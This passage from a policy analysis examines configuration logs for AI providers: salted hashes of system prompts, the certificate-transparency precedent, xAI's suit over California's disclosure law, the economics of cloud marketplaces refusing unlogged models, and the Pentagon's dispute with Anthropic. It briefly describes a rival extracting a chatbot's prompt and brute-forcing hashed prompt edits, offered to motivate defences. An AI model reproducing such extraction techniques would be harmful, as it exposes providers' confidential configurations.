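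### Logging only the hash of a prompt

Suppose Lark's provider logs Lark's system prompt only as a hash. Entry 41 has the hash 9f2c…71e0, and entry 42, from 17 March, has 47ab…c30d.

A customer who reads entry 42 learns only that the provider has declared a new prompt. The customer can't tell whether the provider fixed a typo or began taking payment for its recommendations, but can rerun its own tests or ask the provider what changed.

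An auditor who receives the text can recompute the hash, get 47ab…c30d, and confirm that this is the text the provider committed to on 17 March, not a tidier version written after someone complained. Comparing it with the text behind entry 41 reveals the travel-insurance sentence. The auditor can then report, without publishing the rest of the prompt, that entry 42 added a commercial recommendation. Confirming that Lark's servers used the prompt would take attestation or access to the servers.

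Hashing the prompt alone would be unsafe. Suppose a rival gets Lark to repeat its old prompt, hashes the result and gets the logged hash, 9f2c…71e0, which confirms that its copy is exact. When entry 42 appears, the rival guesses that the provider has added a sentence about a commercial partner, and writes a program that tries 200 insurers in 10,000 phrasings each. A laptop could hash all two million candidates within a few minutes, and a match would reveal both the partner and the wording.

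The provider can prevent this by adding a random value to the prompt before hashing it. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values of 32 hexadecimal characters, and the rival would have to try each one with every phrasing of the prompt. The provider stores the value with the prompt and shows both to the auditor.

Adding a random value to the hash has drawbacks that a logging rule would need to address. When Claude 4's prompt leaked in 2025, a plain hash in a public log would have let anyone test whether the leaked copy was exact. With a random value added, only the provider and its auditor could have done so. The provider could publish the value after a fixed delay, but rivals could then test guesses at the old prompt too. A new random value also changes the hash even if the prompt stays the same, so a provider that wanted to hide the insurance edit could pick a new value every day until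 readers learned to ignore the changes. The rule should therefore forbid a new value unless the text has changed.

Providers could also reveal one part of a prompt and keep the rest hidden. Lark's provider could divide its prompt into sections, hash each with its own random value, and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree whose top hash goes into the log. It could then show an advertising regulator only the commercial instructions, with a proof that they belong to entry 42, and keep its rules on weapons secret. But the provider decides which section each sentence goes in, so the advertising regulator would not see the insurance sentence if the provider filed it under "tone".

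An enforcer can use hashes alone to confirm that a log entry exists and, with attestation, to check much of whether the entry matches the running service. To confirm that the entry is complete or harmless, the enforcer or an auditor it trusts must see the provider's secrets, including the whole prompt. Hashes make this tolerable for the provider by limiting the readers to one auditor bound to confidentiality.

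### Hidden names in certificate logs

Certificate logs have already been through a dispute about secrecy. Some organisations did not want the names of internal systems to appear in public, and Symantec offered an option to keep full domain names out of the logs. According to Stark and colleagues, Symantec meant the option for such private domains, but several large public websites had selected it by accident. Chrome rejected Chase's rewards site in 2016 because of this option.

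Most of those sites fixed the problem within weeks, but a few did not. In the week ending 2 July 2018, almost two years later, eight of the ten websites that caused the most logging errors in Chrome were still using stripped names.

The browser had good reason to refuse, because the domain owner, the only party able to judge the entry, cannot find it once the name is removed. Stark and colleagues warn that accepting such entries would compromise the purpose of the system. They add that internal names can leak anyway through domain registrations and the lookups computers make to find a website. When they wrote, engineers had not agreed whether to allow any redaction.

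A hashed prompt is less damaging, because an auditor who receives the text can still judge it. But the episode is a good reason to settle the format early. Symantec sold a form of secrecy that the enforcer did not recognise, so visitors to its customers' sites got error messages. If each AI provider chose what to hide, an enforcer would face the same choice between breaking popular services and accepting entries that nobody can use.

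### xAI's suit against California

xAI has already gone to court over a disclosure rule that asks for more than a hash and less than a prompt. The high-level summary of training data that California's AB 2013 requires covers 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data. The law does not require the datasets themselves or the model's weights.

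xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and the next day posted a limited disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was too vague. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap.

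On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued in general terms without alleging that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. He also noted that xAI called the word "dataset" undefined but used it with ease in its own complaint. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries without suing, which made it harder for xAI to claim that compliance would give away its secrets.

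xAI came closest on free speech, where the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win. It appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the panel appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish remained in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' worry that a ruling for xAI could also undo other disclosure laws.

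The suit suggests that a provider may post the minimum and go to court at the same time, though one company's lawsuit says little about how the others would respond. A hashed log would give such a provider a weaker trade-secret claim. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its data sources could tip off rivals, whereas a hash with a random value would tell them only when something had changed. (The timing could itself be sensitive, for example if a run of entries showed that a new model was coming.)

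Secrecy could, however, weaken the state's defense against a free speech challenge. Judge Bernal applied a less demanding test because he thought the summaries probably counted as commercial speech, information that helps people choose between products. Hashes alone don't help people choose between chatbots. A legislature would probably do better to require a plain statement beside each hash, such as "system prompt changed, commercial recommendation added", and to send the full text only to an auditor. The statement would reveal some of what the hash conceals, but it would also give the provider more to dispute.

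### A public trial

Unlike designs and court cases, a public trial on a live commercial service could show whether an outsider would catch a provider that was trying not to be caught. A provider with paying customers would log every change for three months, and an independent team, perhaps from New York's new research centre at Binghamton, would compare the service with the log. The team would have the public entries, the servers' attestations and a budget for test questions, but not the prompts. A separate auditor would hold the texts and random values.

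The provider would also make some changes without logging them, on dates known only to the auditor. These should include a one-sentence edit to the prompt, a switch to lower numerical precision and a small adjustment to word probabilities, since each tests a different weakness. The team would publish how many of these changes it found, how long it took, how often it raised a false alarm and what the work cost. A second team would try to recover the hidden prompts from the log.

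If the first team caught every unlogged change using attestations and test questions, an enforcer could rely on automatic checks, as Chrome does. If it caught the change in precision but missed the insurance sentence in the prompt, device makers and marketplaces could police the model, but policing the prompt would require the right to read the provider's records.

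## Can an enforcer afford to refuse a frontier model?

An enforcer that could spot every missing log entry would still have to be willing to turn the provider away. Chrome risked little by rejecting one website's certificate, because the site's owner could get an equivalent the same day. A frontier model, one of the few most capable models on sale, may have no equal substitute. If a marketplace stops selling it, some customers will switch to another model, but others will move their business to a seller that still offers it. The provider knows this and can wait to see whether the marketplace will actually drop the model.

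### What each side stands to lose

In a simple model, a provider has a financial reason to log if:

(share of revenue through the enforcer) × (share of those customers who would not follow it elsewhere) × (total revenue) > (cost of logging)

Suppose a provider earns $10 billion a year and makes 20% of its sales through one cloud marketplace, which refuses to list its model because the provider keeps no configuration log. If customers responsible for 75% of those sales buy the same model elsewhere, and the rest stay with the marketplace and switch to a different model, the provider loses 0.2 × 0.25 × $10 billion, or $0.5 billion a year.

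If a second marketplace of the same size refuses on the same day, the refusals affect 40% of the provider's revenue. Customers now have fewer convenient places to go. If 75% of them stay and switch models, the provider loses 0.4 × 0.75 × $10 billion, or $3 billion. The loss more than doubles because the share of revenue affected doubles and more customers stay when they can't easily move to the other marketplace.

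The marketplace loses money too. Suppose it keeps 20% of each sale as a fee, and its customers spend $2 on its other cloud services for every $1 they spend on the model. Suppose also that customers who leave take with them a tenth of that other spending, on which the marketplace would have made a 30% profit.

| Invented figures, per year | One marketplace refuses | Two refuse together |
|---|---|---|
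| Provider's sales through them | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Sales the provider loses | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Sales that leave each marketplace | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Fees each marketplace loses | $300 million | $100 million |
| Profit each loses on other services | $90 million | $30 million |
| Each marketplace's total loss | $390 million | $130 million |

If logging cost the provider $50 million a year, also an invented figure, the threat of either refusal would seem to be reason enough to log. A provider that believed the threat would start logging, no customer would leave, and the marketplace would lose nothing. But a provider might reasonably doubt that a marketplace would give up $390 million a year to get a public record. A threat of joint refusal is easier to believe than a threat from one marketplace, because each marketplace risks a third as much and the provider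 risks six times as much.

### Where a leading provider's revenue comes from

Anthropic published its IPO prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), 48% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who bought Claude through those three companies' clouds, up from 11% in 2023. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* puts total revenue for that half at $16.29 billion, so about $7.8 billion came through the clouds. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) gives the same 48%, but for January to September. If the three had equal shares, which the press reports don't establish, each would account for 16% of revenue, not far from the invented 20%.

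OpenAI has put off its listing until next year, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports, so it has published no comparable prospectus. Its best-known product is a consumer chatbot, and it may depend on cloud providers much less than Anthropic does.

A provider may even save money on customers who follow it out of a marketplace, because it no longer pays the marketplace's fee on their purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that margin, in the example of one marketplace refusing alone, the provider loses $0.5 billion of sales, on which it would have kept 65% after serving costs and the 20% fee, or $325 million. But if the customers who leave the marketplace with it all buy directly, it saves the 20% fee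 on their $1.5 billion of purchases, or $300 million. Its net loss is $25 million, which is less than the assumed cost of logging, so it would not log. If two marketplaces refuse together, the same calculation gives a net loss of $1.75 billion.

The real fee may be higher than 20%. Anthropic records the whole amount a cloud customer pays as revenue, including the cloud's share, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its fees to channel partners, which include the clouds, rose by $2.7 billion in a year. If nearly all of that went to the three clouds, they kept about a third of what their customers paid. With a fee that high, a cloud would lose more by refusing Claude, and Anthropic would lose less. But some of the fee may pay for the servers that run Claude, which Anthropic would have to replace for any customer who came to it directly.

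Anthropic could also replace some lost customers. It told investors that demand for Claude consistently exceeds the computing power available, so others could use the capacity those customers gave up. But the company has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it owes much of that however little its customers use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If growth slowed, Anthropic would have to pay for idle capacity, and each lost customer would hurt more.

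A cloud company could harm Anthropic far more by withholding computing power than by delisting Claude. Anthropic warns that moving its work to other suppliers would be "costly" and "time-consuming". But its commitments include $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, and both companies own shares in it, so neither would readily risk that revenue and investment over missing log entries.

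Other enforcers affect smaller parts of Anthropic's business. According to Kahn, roughly 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, so app-store subscriptions can account for at most about a fifth. No single customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although the five largest together supplied about a quarter. Many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, so a large buyer can act quickly. But Anthropic is now offering discounts to businesses that accept non-cancellable multi-year contracts, and a buyer that wants a logging term would do best to ask for it before signing one.

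### How easily customers could switch

The number of customers who would follow a refused model depends on how many have a workable alternative. Zapier, which sells automation software, polled 500 American executives in 2026. ITPro reports that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off service the next day, and that 27% rely on AI vendors for nearly all their operations. These figures probably overstate how many would be stuck, because a logging rule would come with months of notice. They also don't show how many of the rest already use several models.

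Customers lost access to Anthropic's top models in the summer of 2026, when the company received an order to block foreign nationals from them. Jan Karstens, the technology chief of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. He said teams that had planned for losing a supplier "barely noticed", while the others had to scramble. This is one executive's impression, but it suggests that the share of customers who can switch depends as much on preparation as on the quality of rival models.

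Rival models also seem similar enough for some spending to move between them. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) considers slow by its standards. He thinks customers disliked several of its recent models, had trouble with Fable's data retention rules, and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions claims that demand dips in that quarter anyway. If he is right about the models, a marketplace that refused Claude would keep more of its customers than the invented 25%, at least while OpenAI's models were about as good.

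### The Pentagon's refusal of Claude

The largest test of whether a buyer can refuse a frontier model began as a dispute over how the buyer could use it. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and in September they began negotiating Claude's place on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform (UA.News' *Anthropic seeks rehearing in Pentagon supply chain risk case*). The Pentagon would not let a private vendor limit how it used a product it had bought, and insisted on being free to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

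Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, but days later he tried to cut the company off. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, on 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth also required military contractors and suppliers to end commercial ties with it.

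The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two statutes. According to Anthropic's (2026) opening brief on appeal, one determination was dated 3 March but reached the company only on 19 March. Anthropic kept its two limits and sued in two courts, with different results.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
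| Early ruling | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld, 2–1, on 25 September |
| Latest step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to its models after delivery, but Lin found that it had no such access in national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her as accepting that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She objected instead to the broad penalties. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported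 the next day that the government would probably appeal.

The judges in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). In September two of the three upheld it. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the statute depends on what a company does, whatever its reasons. The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude,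 or contractors from using it in work for other customers.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, since the court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, still called Anthropic "definitely" a supply chain risk.

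The Pentagon found it slow and awkward to stop using Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a report from March that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was still using it to support the bombing campaign in Iran. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September officials expected to move all classified AI work to other models by October. The move would take until about seven months after the order to stop, even though the Pentagon had an enormous budget and a strong desire to leave.

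The alternatives also came with limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a television interview in which Michael complained that Anthropic also forbids battlefield management and weapons development. Still, the Pentagon refused Anthropic over conditions that OpenAI partly shares.

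Anthropic lost money but did not give in. The $200 million contract was about 4% of its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. Anthropic claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, though Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has awarded damages. Its revenue still rose about fourteenfold in the first half of 2026, and it raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut in November. The Pentagon was asking it to abandon two limits it had defended in public, so its refusal is weak evidence of how a provider would respond to a request for hashes. The dispute is better evidence of what a buyer loses by refusing a provider's model.

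The government also still wanted the Anthropic model that was hardest for it to replace. In May Michael described Mythos, a model that is especially good at finding software vulnerabilities, as "a separate national security moment". In August Lin cited officials' continuing discussions with Anthropic about Mythos as evidence that they did not really fear sabotage. In December Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to approved American public-sector security teams through a government section of Amazon's cloud (unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026)). The consultancy Booz Allen says that one of its analysts used an earlier version to review eight live systems in 12 days, work that would previously have taken a larger team months. Any enforcer of logging would be similarly tempted to exempt the model its own staff or customers needed most.

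A configuration log would have answered part of the Pentagon's complaint. Katsas worried that Anthropic could manipulate Claude's design in future changes, and a hash of each delivered model would let the Pentagon confirm that it was still running the version it had tested. The log would not address restrictions already trained into that version. Judging by the two rulings, a buyer might safely refuse an unlogged service if it announced the condition in advance, applied it to every vendor, and did no more than decline to buy. Even so, few agencies would want a fight of this size, and GSA narrowed its AI clause after vendors objected to earlier drafts.

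### Refusing together

Browser makers enforced logging one after another. Google could risk going first because CAs could not ignore Chrome, although some users did switch browsers. Each browser that followed risked less because CAs were already logging.

Cloud companies would find it harder to follow that order. The first cloud to act would bear the larger loss in the example above, and its competitors would profit by waiting to take the customers who left. It could announce that it would enforce the rule only once another cloud had done the same, but such a public promise starts to look like an agreement between competitors.

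American competition law generally lets a company choose whom to deal with, but treats an agreement among competitors to shut someone out much more severely. Courts tend to be more tolerant of shared technical standards that serve a legitimate purpose and apply equally to everyone. A logging rule could qualify, since any provider could meet it and return within days. But the clouds sell AI models of their own, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that they could favour those models and that its ties to them have already attracted antitrust scrutiny. A rival that all three delisted at the same time would have obvious grounds to sue.

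The clouds could reduce the danger by deciding separately. An independent standards body could define what counts as a valid log, and each cloud could decide whether and when to require one, without discussing prices or particular providers with the others. Each would have to apply the rule to its own models from the start. A government requirement would be even safer.

### Penalties short of refusal

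A milder penalty can be more believable than a ban because the enforcer loses less by imposing it. The enforcer would lose least with a label, since a marketplace could mark a model "no configuration log" and lose almost nothing. The label's effect would depend on whether buyers cared. Chrome's first penalty worked on CAs that had advertised the green company name to their customers, but no AI provider has promised its customers a log. A label would matter more if large buyers set their purchasing software to exclude any model that carried it.

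An aggregator could rank hosts of open models last if they don't keep configuration logs, but a lower ranking would hardly affect Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because customers look for those models by name.

A higher fee would put more pressure on providers. In the invented example, a marketplace that charged unlogged models five percentage points more would collect an extra $100 million a year on $2 billion of sales. The provider would pay twice what logging costs, and the marketplace would gain $100 million instead of losing $390 million by refusing the model. Five points on the $7.8 billion that Anthropic actually sold through the clouds would come to about $390 million in half a year. The provider might respond by raising its prices or steering customers to its own API, which limits how high the surcharge could go. A marketplace that kept the money would also benefit if providers never started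 logging, but it could remove that incentive by returning the surcharge to the affected customers as credit.

The most promising penalty may be to close an unlogged model to new customers, as Bedrock already does with models it is about to retire. Few existing customers would leave, but a fast-growing provider could still lose a lot. Anthropic had just over 950 customers spending at least $100,000 a year in September 2025 and more than 11,900 a year later. Some of the added customers must already have been buying smaller amounts, and many buy directly from Anthropic. But a freeze on new customers across the three clouds in September 2025 would have closed the most convenient route to many of them.
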